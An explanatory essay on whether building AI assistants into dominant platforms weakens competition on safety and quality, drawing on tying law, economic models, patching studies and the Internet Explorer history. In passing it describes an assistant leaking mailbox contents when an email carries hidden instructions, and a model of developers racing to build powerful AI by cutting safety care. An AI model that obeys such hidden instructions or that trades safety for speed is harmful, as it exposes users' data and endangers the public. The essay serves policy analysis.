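# Whether bundling AI into dominant platforms weakens competition on safety and quality

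## What tying, bundling and defaults are

An office worker who opens Microsoft Word to draft a letter may find Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, already inside the program, without having searched for an assistant, compared several or installed one. Copilot features also appear in Outlook, Excel and OneNote. An AI assistant is a product built on a general-purpose AI model that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple have all put one into products that people already use. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), estimates in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's products for their daily work.

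A company in that position has a distribution advantage because it can reach users through a product they already have, whatever the merits of the new one. That may let a developer win users without making its assistant more reliable or safer, and it may discourage rivals from trying. Lawyers and economists had the same worry about browsers, media players and office software, and most of the vocabulary comes from those disputes.

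### How a second product reaches the user

Tying means supplying one product (the tying product) only together with another (the tied product). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) distinguish contractual ties from technical ones. In a contractual tie, the customer must accept the tied product as a condition of the deal. In the 1990s, for example, Microsoft required PC makers that licensed Windows to license its browser, Internet Explorer, as well. In a technical tie, the seller builds the tied product into the tying product, as Microsoft did with Windows Media Player and Windows.

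Bundling means selling products as a package. In a pure bundle, the products are sold only together, such as an office suite whose word processor and spreadsheet could not be bought separately. In a mixed bundle, customers can also buy the products separately, but the package costs less than the parts combined. Microsoft moved from a tie towards something like a mixed bundle when it made binding commitments to the European Commission to offer its office suites without Teams, its chat and meetings program, at a different price.

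A default is the option a user gets without choosing, such as the search engine a new browser uses until someone changes the setting. A choice screen removes the default by making users pick a provider. Preinstalled software is on a device before the buyer first turns it on, like the browser on a new PC. Preinstallation and default status often go together, but not always. For example, a phone can come with two browsers, only one of which opens when the owner taps a link.

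A platform owner can also keep competing products out, by contract or by withholding technical access. Meta's policy barring third-party AI providers from WhatsApp is an example, and is one of the cases covered in JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*.

These practices differ in how hard the product is to avoid. Someone who knows where the setting is can change a default in a minute, and can usually delete or ignore a preinstalled program. A customer who wants only half of a mixed bundle loses the discount. With a tie or a pure bundle, the customer has to take both products, though most people can still ignore the unwanted one and get a rival's as well. A technical tie may prevent even that, if the program cannot be uninstalled or the main product works badly without it. If the platform owner shuts rivals out, users have to switch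 platforms to get a rival's product.

Besides affecting whether users switch, bundling can deprive a rival of its route to customers before any customer has made a choice. For example, PC makers hesitated to install a second browser alongside Internet Explorer because every extra program added to their testing and support costs.

### Quality, reliability and safety

Quality is the broadest of the three words. The European Commission uses it to cover, among other things, the variety of uses a product offers, how well it integrates with other products, and the security and privacy protection it provides. Reliability is how often a product correctly does what it is offered to do. Safety is how well a product avoids harming its users or other people, including through security flaws and misuse.

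An AI assistant can be reliable but unsafe. For example, it might summarise a mailbox accurately but leak the contents whenever an incoming email contains hidden instructions. Users will notice a bad summary fairly soon but may never notice the leak. Safety is often what economists call a credence attribute, a feature that buyers cannot judge well even after using the product.

Three questions need separate answers: whether rivals are foreclosed, whether quality suffers and whether safety suffers. Rivals are foreclosed when they are denied so many customers, or so much data or access, that they can no longer compete effectively. A tied assistant might drive out its rivals and still be the best one available. Even in a market with many rivals, every assistant might be unsafe, because buyers cannot tell which are safer and sellers gain little by improving safety. Market shares help show whether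 rivals are foreclosed but are almost no use for judging safety.

### Tying law in the United States

American courts treat certain ties as illegal "per se", meaning that judges condemn them without examining actual market conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the traditional test in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital in the New Orleans area required every surgical patient to use anesthesiologists from a single firm. It turned away Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist, because of that arrangement, and he sued. To win under the per se rule, a plaintiff must show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power over the tying product, that it uses this power to force buyers to take the tied product, and that the tie closes off a substantial volume of commerce.

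Whether two items count as separate products depends on whether buyers want to choose them separately. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*, the Supreme Court treated surgery and anesthesia as separate products, though they are used together, because patients and surgeons often asked for particular anesthesiologists. Hyde still lost, because the Court saw no sign that the hospital had the power to force anything on patients. About 70 percent of the patients living in the parish went to other hospitals.

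The rule exists partly to protect quality. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that a tie can shelter "a potentially inferior product" from competition. It suggested this might happen at the hospital, which kept about half of the anesthesia fees, if only less able doctors would accept that split in return for guaranteed work. Neither lower court had found that this had happened.

The hospital also defended the exclusive contract on quality grounds, arguing that it secured round-the-clock cover, professional standards and well-maintained equipment. The Court rejected this defence because a buyer or seller can generally protect quality by writing specifications that any supplier must meet. Similarly, a platform owner worried about unsafe assistants could publish security requirements for all assistants, including its own, instead of excluding its rivals' assistants.

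The lower court had treated patients' inability to judge medical quality as a source of the hospital's market power. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that patients who cannot evaluate anesthesia are indifferent between certified anesthesiologists with or without a tie, so the tie takes away no choice that they would have made on the merits. On that reasoning, attributes that buyers cannot judge, including safety, count for almost nothing in the analysis. The argument is probably weaker outside medicine, because it relies on certification, which had already set a minimum standard for every doctor in the comparison. The Court also conceded in a footnote that buyers may miss what a package means for quality, and that a tie may then impede competition on the merits.

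The per se rule has had less force for software since 2001, when the federal appeals court in Washington told the trial court to judge the tying of Internet Explorer to Windows under the "rule of reason". Under this standard, plaintiffs must prove that the tie actually harmed competition in the market for the tied product and that the harm outweighs the tie's benefits.

The appeals court objected to the older test mainly because it is backward-looking. The first company to merge two functions will always face evidence of separate demand for the second, because people previously bought it separately. The first carmaker to include a starter motor would have had the same problem. The judges also noted that nearly all sellers of operating systems included a browser, even those without market power, which suggests that bundling had real advantages. One possible advantage was that independent developers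 could rely on every machine having the browser's programming interfaces.

The judges limited this ruling to software that serves as a platform for other companies' applications and is combined with functions that complement it. An assistant inside Windows fits that description well, but it is less clear that one inside a messaging app does. The browser case did not show how the weighing works in practice, because the Justice Department soon dropped the tying claim.

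The same judgment also decided whether Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, and that part gives some idea of how a court might treat a defence of integration. The court rejected Microsoft's general claims about the benefits of integration but accepted its specific technical reasons for sometimes overriding the user's default browser, because the plaintiffs had not rebutted them.

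### Tying under Article 102 in the European Union

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. According to the European Commission, tying distorts competition when four conditions hold:

- the tying and tied products are separate, which again depends on whether customers want the tied product independently;
- the company is dominant in the market for the tying product;
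- customers cannot obtain the tying product without the tied one, a condition known as coercion;
- the tie is capable of excluding rivals.

Dominance is generally unlikely, but possible, below a market share of 40 percent, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026).

Coercion is a weaker condition than the word suggests. It can exist even when the tied product is free, when nobody has to use it, and when the customer can install a competitor's product alongside it. In the Commission's view, letting customers uninstall the product generally doesn't remove the coercion, because they still had to take it. An AI assistant included in an office suite could therefore meet this condition even if customers can switch it off.

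Most of the argument therefore concerns the fourth condition. The Commission accepts that it may have to examine the effects more closely when the tied product is free and alternatives are easy to get, as is the case with many AI assistants. Relevant factors include economies of scale, network effects and user inertia, though inertia may matter less among business customers. The Commission also considers whether the tie creates an advantage that comes from coercion rather than the tied product's quality, and that rivals are unlikely to offset. A 2024 draft of the guidelines relied more heavily on presumptions, and the law firm White & Case describes the partial retreat in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*.

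Because tying need only be "capable" of restricting competition, the Commission does not have to prove that any rival left the market or that any product got worse. A finding of abusive tying is therefore some evidence about foreclosure, but it may not be evidence about quality or safety.

Both can still count as harms. The European Commission lists lower quality among the ways abuse hurts consumers, and its definition of quality includes security and privacy. Injury to outsiders, such as people whom a fraudster cheats with an assistant's help, is harder to classify. The Commission's list of quality attributes is open-ended but does not mention such injury.

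A dominant company can also defend a tie as objectively necessary, for instance to protect the security of its service or the safety of a product. Or it may argue that the tie brings efficiencies, such as a better product, that benefit consumers and outweigh the damage to competition. The company must prove its claims, and vague or theoretical ones are not enough. The necessity defence also fails if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. In the Windows Media Player case, the EU's General Court rejected the argument that integration had produced superior technical performance.

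The main limit on safety justifications comes from the Hilti case, in which a nail gun maker required buyers of its patented nail cartridges to buy its nails too. The court held in 1991 that it is not a dominant company's job to eliminate, on its own initiative, products it considers dangerous or inferior, whether or not it is right about them. This is a serious obstacle for a platform owner that distrusts other companies' assistants. The owner has a better case when a rival asks for interoperability, the ability to work with the platform's features and data. It may refuse if granting the request would compromise the integrity or security of its products, but it has to prove that.

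### Rules that need no finding of abuse

Courts and regulators apply these tests to conduct that has already begun. Two newer regimes instead set rules for a company's future conduct, based on its market position.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service. The company then has obligations on default settings, user choice, interoperability and the favouring of its own products, whether or not it has ever abused its position. The Commission designated Microsoft for Windows in September 2023. *Getting down to business?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the Act covers only certain "core platform services", which include operating systems but not enterprise software. The Act may therefore cover Copilot in Windows but not Copilot in Word. When a gatekeeper opens its system to others, the Act allows it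 to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity.

The UK regime dates from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can give a company strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity if the activity has a link to the UK, the company's turnover passes a threshold, and the company has both substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The investigation normally takes up to nine months, and the CMA has to look at least five years ahead in its assessment.

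Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for the designated company, but does not itself change anything for users. The CMA needs no evidence of past or present harm to impose a requirement, though it must consult publicly and show that the requirement is proportionate. It can use a broader power, the pro-competition intervention, only after a further investigation finds an adverse effect on competition. Macfarlanes, in an article on the inquiry into Microsoft that the CMA opened in May 2026, knew of no such further investigation and described the CMA as cautious in using its powers so far.

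Every conduct requirement has to serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Safety is not named among these objectives, and the CMA would most likely consider it when judging whether a requirement is proportionate. The CMA accepts that technical integration can improve security and performance. It also suspects that the same design choices can raise rivals' costs and lock customers in, and it has asked for evidence on how to balance openness against security, privacy and reliability.

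## How bundling could raise or lower investment in quality and safety

Courts and regulators distrust ties because they suspect that a company can use its power over one product to take over the market for another. Economists call this the leverage theory. From the 1950s, scholars influenced by Aaron Director of the University of Chicago argued that the theory was wrong because a monopolist gains nothing by doing this. If they were right, a platform owner that ties an assistant to its platform must have some other motive, which may be harmless.

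### The Chicago argument

Suppose buyers will pay up to 120 for a platform with an assistant. The platform costs nothing to supply and an assistant costs 5. Many companies make equally good assistants, so competition keeps their price at 5. The platform owner can charge 115 for the platform alone, which leaves the buyer 5 to spend on any company's assistant. Or it can tie the two, charge 120 for the package and spend 5 supplying the assistant. It earns 115 either way. Charging 20 for the assistant wouldn't help, because buyers would then pay only 100 for the platform.

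Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes a similar example from Richard Posner. A customer will pay $1 for a unit of computing, which takes a second of machine time and ten punch cards. The computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. If it requires the customer to buy its cards at 10 cents each, it has to give the machine time away.

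The argument implies that a platform owner should welcome better assistants from other companies. Suppose independent developers produce an assistant that is worth 10 more to buyers and still sells for 5. Buyers will now pay 130 for the pair, so the owner can raise the price of its platform to 125. If it tied its own weaker assistant instead, it would still earn 115. On this view, a tie suggests that the owner's assistant is at least as good or that selling the two together saves money. Chicago writers also mentioned the protection of goodwill, which could be a safety motive because customers may well blame the platform when another company's assistant leaks their files.

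The single monopoly profit theory was very influential. In 1985 the U.S. Justice Department's guidelines described tying as generally lacking significant anticompetitive potential. Critics have since challenged the theory on several grounds, and the legal scholar Elhauge (2009) declared it dead in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*.

### When tying does pay

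Whinston objects that the Chicago argument rules out the danger by assumption. If companies can supply assistants at 5 each however few they sell, no tie can put them out of business. A company with large fixed costs, such as a developer of large AI models, is more vulnerable because it has to sell enough to cover them. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra identify significant economies of scale and scope in the market for these models, which they think may push it towards concentration.

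A numerical example based on Whinston's model illustrates the effect of a tie. An office suite is worth 100 to every buyer and costs nothing to supply. An AI assistant is worth 30, with or without the suite. The suite's owner can supply an assistant for 8 per customer, while a rival can supply an equally good one for 5 but also has fixed costs of 2 per customer. If the owner sells the products separately, the rival serves everyone at a price just under 8 and makes a profit of about 1 per customer. The owner earns 100 per customer from the suite.

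Now suppose the owner redesigns the suite so that it comes only with its own assistant. It then loses a suite sale whenever a buyer prefers the rival's assistant to the package, so it will cut the package's price sharply to prevent that. If the rival stays and charges as little as 5, the owner has to sell the package for 105 and earns 97 after costs, which is less than before. But the rival sells nothing and cannot recover its fixed costs. Once it leaves, the owner can charge 130 and earn 122. Buyers, who previously gained 22, now gain nothing. The tie is profitable only because it removes the rival, which in this example was the more efficient producer. *An Introduction to Whinston's Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston* (Garces, 2012) describes this argument as the first formal proof that tying could shut out competitors.

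The rival will leave only if it expects the tie to last. If the owner could easily go back to selling the suite alone, it would do so once the tie started to cost it money, and the rival would know this. In this version of the model, a tie that the owner can reverse at will therefore changes nothing. Product design matters because it can make a tie hard to reverse. Whinston mentions the accusation that IBM built extra storage into its central processors to stop other companies from selling compatible memory. By the same reasoning, an assistant built deep into an office suite threatens rivals more than one bundled only through pricing.

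The result depends on who the buyers are. If many people want an assistant but have little use for the suite, the tie may leave the rival unharmed or even help it. When buyers differ in how much they value the suite, tying can also be profitable even if the owner hasn't committed to it in advance. The Chicago conclusion holds if nobody can use an assistant without the platform, because the owner then shares in the gains from every improvement through platform sales. It fails if assistants are also useful without the platform or if buyers can fall back on an inferior platform. Many assistants run in any web browser, so the Chicago conclusion probably doesn't fit them well. It better fits an assistant that is useful only through one phone maker's operating system.

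A platform that is essential today may not remain so. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows how a monopolist can protect its main monopoly by tying a complementary product to it. The complement's maker may be the company most likely to build a competing platform, and it may find that worthwhile only if it can first earn money from the complement. In the earlier example, tying a weaker assistant cost the platform owner 10. If the tie lowers the chance of losing 115 next year by ten percentage points, it saves an expected 11.5, which is more than it cost. In a presentation on the Justice Department's website, Waldman says the model "in some sense formalizes" the government's case about Microsoft and the browser company Netscape.

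AI assistants may pose a similar threat to platform owners. If people start asking an assistant to write, search and schedule for them, they may care less about which office suite or operating system they use. This explanation for tying requires the platform owner to believe something like that. It would not explain a tie to a product that could never become a substitute for the platform.

Many assistants are also free, at least in their basic versions, which creates a separate motive for bundling. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon 2019; journal version 2021) studies markets where a company earns money from each user in some other way, such as advertising. Such a company would like to pay people to use its product. But if a search engine paid for searches, people would write programs to run searches all day, and advertisers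 would get nothing for their money, so companies don't set prices below zero. Credit card companies can pay their users cashback because the purchases that earn it also bring in fees.

To see why the price floor matters, suppose a platform is worth 100 to each user, the owner's assistant is worth 10 and a rival's is worth 13. Assistants cost nothing to run and earn 8 per user from advertisers. If the owner doesn't tie, it gives its assistant away, but the rival can charge 3 and still win every user. The rival then makes 11 per user, 3 from the price and 8 from advertising, and the owner makes 100 per user from the platform.

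If the owner ties, it can sell the package for 97. At that price, buyers are as well off as they would be if they got the rival's assistant for free, and the rival cannot charge less than zero. The owner collects 97 from buyers and 8 from advertisers, for a total of 105. The tie is in effect a hidden payment of 3 to each user. If negative prices were practical, the rival would also pay users, and the owner would have to cut the package price to 89. Its total, including advertising, would then be 97, and the Chicago result would hold again.

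Users end up with the worse assistant in this example, yet each is 3 better off because the package is cheaper. Choi and Jeon trace this gain to their assumption that all consumers are alike. If the rival's assistant were already free, as many assistants are, users would gain nothing from the tie. The owner also has less reason to tie when people use both products. If it gains 8 from each user who uses only its assistant and gives everyone a discount of 3, the tie becomes unprofitable once more than 62.5 percent of users also use the rival's. Running costs are zero in the model, and the result holds only if they stay fairly low, which is less certain for AI than for a media player.

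### When a safety improvement pays for itself

These models explain how a better product can lose to a tied one. They offer little insight into how much the winner will then spend on improving its product, and even less into safety.

Suppose a developer could protect its assistant against hidden instructions in incoming emails. The work costs 30. If every user compared assistants and could see the difference, the improvement would bring in 40 of extra profit from new and retained customers. The developer would also avoid some of the losses that follow a failure. It invests if

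40·a·o + p·L > 30

where *a* is the share of users who compare products, *o* is the share of those users who can observe safety, *p* is the fall in the probability of a failure and *L* is what a failure would cost the developer.

| a | o | p | L | Expected benefit | Does the developer invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 40 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | – | 10 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 20 | No |
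| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 | 45 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 | 30 | No, it only breaks even |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 500 | 29 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 55 | Yes |

The top two rows show the basic case against bundling, using an improvement that anyone can see, such as a faster response. People who find an assistant already open in the program they use have less reason to look for another, so *a* falls. The best evidence on how far it falls comes from the history of search defaults. In the example, a fall from 1 to 0.25 is enough to make a worthwhile improvement unprofitable.

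Safety is harder to sell because it is a credence attribute. A user whose assistant has never leaked a file cannot tell whether it is well protected or whether no attacker has tried. With *o* at 0.5, the improvement does not recover its cost even if every user compares products. With *o* at 0.1 and every user comparing, the developer still earns slightly less than the 30 it would have to spend. Ordering a company to unbundle may raise *a*, but it does not give users a new way to detect security flaws.

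Independent testing, mandatory incident reports or certification could raise *o*. Large corporate customers may also have security staff who can examine a product properly, so *o* is probably higher for office software than for a consumer messaging app. These measures help more when *a* is also high, because a safer product can't gain customers from safety information if nobody is choosing between products.

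A developer's own losses from failure can give it a reason to invest even when competition is weak. If a failure costs the developer 500, reducing its probability by 5 percentage points is worth 25, whether or not customers notice the improvement. A large platform could have more to lose than a company that sells only an assistant. A serious leak might reduce sales of its email, storage and office software and attract more attention from regulators. If the loss from a failure, *L*, is 1,000 instead of 500, the developer invests even when only a quarter of users compare products.

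A large platform can still have a small *L*. Part of the loss after a failure comes from customers leaving. If leaving is hard, they may stay, so the lock-in that reduced *a* also reduces *L*. A start-up with one product could go bankrupt over an incident that a platform company would settle with one quarter's profits. Which effect is bigger probably depends on the incident.

By bringing in more users, bundling can make some safety work worthwhile that a small developer could not afford. Fixing a software flaw costs about the same for one million users as for a hundred million, but with a larger user base, the fix protects more people and may keep more of them as customers.

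Even a large *L* may be too small from society's point of view, because it includes only the developer's own losses. If a failure would cost users and outsiders 2,000 in total, the improvement in the example is worth 100 to society, more than three times its price. But a developer that expects to bear 500 of that damage values the improvement at 25.

### Evidence from other markets

Researchers have measured how competition affects safety in several industries, mostly by comparing places or periods with more competitors to those with fewer. None of these studies tests bundling directly.

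Security patches are the closest parallel to AI assistants. Several vendors often share the same flaw, sometimes because their products have code in common, and the number of vendors affected varies. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used this variation to compare how quickly vendors release a fix. Vendors patched faster when direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets did. An early version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition sped up patches by 52 days, and that the threat of another vendor's patch revealing the flaw sped them up by another 24.

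The setting probably helped competition work. When two companies have to fix the same flaw, customers can see which takes longer, so *o* is unusually high. The 2005 version also found evidence that scale helps, since a product with 10 percent higher sales received its patch about two and a half days sooner.

*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the opposite for web browsers. Browser makers took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw after learning of it, based on 586 flaws from 2007 to 2016. Patches came about five days sooner when there was one fewer competitor. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), used data from 2009 to 2018 and again found faster patching in more concentrated markets.

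In Jo's model, browsers are free and companies compete for users only on security. Each company's share of the users willing to switch depends on how secure its browser is relative to the others. Each company's effort is proportional to √((1 − B)(n − 1))/n, where *n* is the number of companies and *B* is the share of users who stay with their browser regardless of security. A monopolist makes no effort, because users have no alternative. Effort is highest with two companies and falls by about a third as the number rises to eight, since each company can expect to win fewer users. Loyalty can reduce effort by more. If three-quarters of users never switch, every company makes half the effort it would if all of them were willing to switch.

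Loyal users don't compare, so 1 − *B* plays almost the same role as *a* in the earlier example. The model suggests that a market with two or three assistants could have fairly good security as long as users switch between them, and that a default that discourages switching could harm security even with many competitors. The data give this some support. Browser makers with more than 40 or 50 percent of the market patched more slowly, though the effect was statistically significant under only one of the two estimation methods.

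The five-day figure needs some caution. The number of competitors ranged only from four to eight during the decade, so the estimate depends on a handful of changes in the market, and three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Jo also found that patches came about 50 days sooner when researchers made a flaw public on schedule. Disclosure may not have caused all of that difference, because the research programs often published a flaw once the vendor had released a patch.

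Patching speed is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it leaves out how many flaws a product has when it goes on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the choice between fixing bugs before release and patching them afterwards. A vendor with a larger market has more reason to release a product early with more bugs and fix them later, since one patch serves every customer. In the model, a monopolist still releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. A platform owner with a large user base could therefore patch quickly but still release products with many bugs.

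Competition among English hospitals appears to have saved lives. *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a 2006 reform that gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals fixed prices. Before that, local agencies had bargained with hospitals over price and quantity. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010; journal version 2013) compared how results changed after the reform in areas where patients did and did not have several hospitals within reach. The data covered 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, at no extra cost.

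Fixed prices were probably important, because a hospital that cannot offer a lower price has to attract patients with better care. In the 1990s, when English hospitals also competed on price, more competition was associated with higher death rates from heart attacks. Free AI assistants resemble the later fixed-price system, since they all have a price of zero. But patients have a strong personal interest in surviving, and usually have a doctor to advise them. Users of an assistant generally have no such adviser, and a failure may harm someone other than the user.

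Competition can lower quality when the harm falls on people other than the customer, as vehicle inspections show. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages compete on service, which for many drivers means a pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93 percent, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised it by 0.07 percentage points. This increase is small, but because only 7 percent of cars fail, it means that with each additional competitor about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

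Several details suggest that competition made garages more lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. New garages, which had not yet built up a customer base, responded most strongly to competition.

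The effect may be far larger where competition is new. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data on more than 15 million inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each area and about half the areas have only one. When a competitor entered, the chance of passing at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with the largest increase where the new company ended a monopoly. The pass rate for emissions tests alone rose about 5 points from 90 percent, so stations turned away half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent. The New York estimate may be small because garages there already had many competitors.

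Barahona and colleagues also looked for an effect on road accidents and found none, even though pass rates for safety checks had risen too. They suggest that drivers still learned about faults such as worn brakes and either repaired them later or drove more carefully. People take more care over their own safety than over air pollution.

An AI assistant can do both kinds of harm. A user who loses money because an assistant gave bad advice has a reason to switch to a better one. But a user who wants help with a fraud would prefer an assistant that asks no questions, and honest users get annoyed when an assistant refuses a harmless request. For safeguards that question or refuse requests, the customer term in the formula can turn negative, so more comparison between assistants makes the developer less willing to invest. Bundling might help here, because a company whose users are unlikely to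 leave can annoy them a little without losing them. Nothing ensures that the company will use that freedom for safety, however, and the Chilean paper itself proposes monopolies that the government selects by public tender and can dismiss.

### Races between developers

AI researchers have raised a more drastic version of the worry that rivalry undermines safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, every team loses everything.

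In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. The equilibrium level of care is μ/(*n*·*e*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the range over which capability can vary, *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team winning safely. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half; with four teams, it is three-quarters. If *e* is only 0.5, two teams take full care and the risk disappears. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because differences in ability then decide the race and cutting corners helps less. In other versions, knowing more about the teams' capabilities increases the danger.

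In this model, safety improves if bundling reduces the number of serious competitors. A platform owner with hundreds of millions of existing users may also be under less pressure to launch first, since it can still reach them if it launches late. But companies without a distribution advantage may respond by racing harder. Much like new garages in New York, companies that can't reach users through a default have to offer something people will go out of their way to get, and that could be a risky new capability.

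The model describes ordinary product markets poorly, though. It assumes a single race with one winner and a disaster that destroys everyone, including the team that caused it. Companies that sell assistants release new versions repeatedly, a company that comes second one month can still make money, and most failures fall far short of ruining the developer. The model is more relevant to developing the most powerful systems than to protecting an email assistant against malicious messages, although the same few companies often do both.

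### One flaw that reaches everyone

Bundling can also change how far a failure spreads. In 2003 a group of security experts, including Bruce Schneier, argued that dependence on a single system is dangerous in itself. Jo divides their argument into two parts, that everyone who uses the same software is open to the same attack, and that a dominant vendor has less incentive to make its software secure.

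The attacks of 2017 support the first part more clearly than the second. The WannaCry ransomware and the Petya malware hit hospitals, telecom companies and ports in many countries, and only computers running Windows were vulnerable. Microsoft had about 87 percent of the desktop market at the time. It had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry struck, but the damage was still enormous because so many organisations used the same system and had not installed the update.

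Spreading users across several assistants can make a failure that affects everyone less likely without changing the expected number of people affected. Suppose 100 million people use one assistant, which has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious flaw that affects all of them. The expected number of people affected is 2 million a year. If the same people are spread evenly over four assistants, each with an independent 2 percent chance of such a flaw, the expected number is still 2 million. The chance that at least one assistant fails rises to almost 8 percent, but the chance that all 100 million people are affected in the same year drops from 2 percent to less than one in six million.

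Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. For lost documents, four small failures may be about as bad as one large one. If the failure stops hospitals or payment systems from working, having a neighbouring hospital that uses a different product matters a great deal. Attackers also gain more from finding a flaw in a product that everyone uses, so the 2 percent may rise as a product grows.

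The four assistants also have to be built on different AI models. Several companies may use the same model, and a weakness in it could affect all their assistants, much as shared flaws affected several software vendors together. A choice screen listing all four would then offer much less protection than it seems to. On the other hand, a company that runs its assistant on its own servers can often repair it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

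## Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player in Windows

Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows for more than twenty years, during which the browser had a strong rival, then almost none, then strong rivals again. Its rate of improvement also varied, which suggests that bundling alone does not determine how much a company invests in a product. This history makes it possible to separate, at least roughly, the effect of bundling from the effect of having no serious competitor.

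### How Microsoft distributed the browser

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and it soon had far more users than any other. Bill Gates put its share at 70 percent in a May 1995 memo, which the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in court. Developers could write software that ran inside Navigator, and Navigator worked on more than fifteen operating systems, so people who relied on such software might no longer need Windows. That prospect was still distant, since Windows 98 offered developers nearly ten thousand programming interfaces, while Navigator and the programming language Java together offered fewer than a thousand. But the threat gave Microsoft a reason to do what Carlton and Waldman describe and use a second product to protect the first.

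At meetings in June 1995, Microsoft executives first proposed that Netscape build on Microsoft's internet technology in the forthcoming Windows 95 instead of offering developers a competing platform there. In return, Microsoft would leave browsers for Apple's computers and some other systems to Netscape. The companies did not reach an agreement. As late as June, Microsoft had planned to sell its own browser in a separate add-on pack, but in July it included the browser at no extra charge in the copies of Windows 95 that it licensed to PC makers.

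The Windows licence forbade PC makers to remove Internet Explorer. Compaq, which sold more Windows PCs than anyone else, replaced the Internet Explorer icon on one model's desktop with an icon that led to Navigator. Microsoft threatened to end Compaq's Windows licence in May 1996, and Compaq restored the icon in June. Microsoft also stopped PC makers from changing what customers saw when they first switched on a machine. Several had used that first screen to offer a list of internet providers, many of which supplied Navigator. Hewlett-Packard complained in a letter of March 1997, which appears in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the appeal ruling in the case that followed. The company blamed the quality of Microsoft's product, or the confusion it caused, for 33 percent of its support calls, and wrote that it would change supplier if it had another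 choice.

Many people got their browser from their internet provider. Netscape charged these providers $15 to $20 a copy, while Microsoft gave them Internet Explorer for free, along with a kit for adding their own branding, and offered the largest ones a place on the Windows desktop. In March 1996 America Online (AOL), the biggest provider, with about five million subscribers, agreed to promote only Internet Explorer and to supply other browsers to no more than 15 percent of its users. Gates had resisted giving AOL a place in Windows because it competed with Microsoft's own online service, MSN, but he gave in to win browser users. Ten other providers accepted similar terms, usually with a limit of 25 percent. Microsoft also told Apple that it might stop making Office for the Mac, and in 1997 Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser.

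After tying Internet Explorer to Windows by contract, Microsoft tied it technically. Jim Allchin, a senior Windows executive, argued in December 1996 that Netscape would win a contest between equally good browsers because it already had 80 percent of the users. He wrote that Microsoft "must leverage Windows more". By then, Microsoft's engineers had started putting browser code into the same files as essential Windows code, so that deleting the browser's files would cripple the computer. Windows 98 had no option to uninstall the browser, and in some situations it opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen Navigator as the default. Microsoft delayed Windows 98 until version 4 of the browser was ready to be included, although PC makers wanted the new system in time for the holiday season.

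### What moved users from Navigator

Different companies measured the following usage shares in different ways. The first two rows are estimates that Microsoft used, the third is based on counts of visits to pages with advertisements, and the last three come from web-traffic firms.

| Date | Internet Explorer | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | about 5% | Navigator, over 80% |
| November 1997 | 36% | Navigator, 55% |
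| August 1998 | 49% | Navigator, 48% |
| Mid-2004 | about 95% | none above 5% |
| September 2010 | just under 50% | Firefox, about 31% |
| May 2012 | about 32% | Chrome, about 32% |

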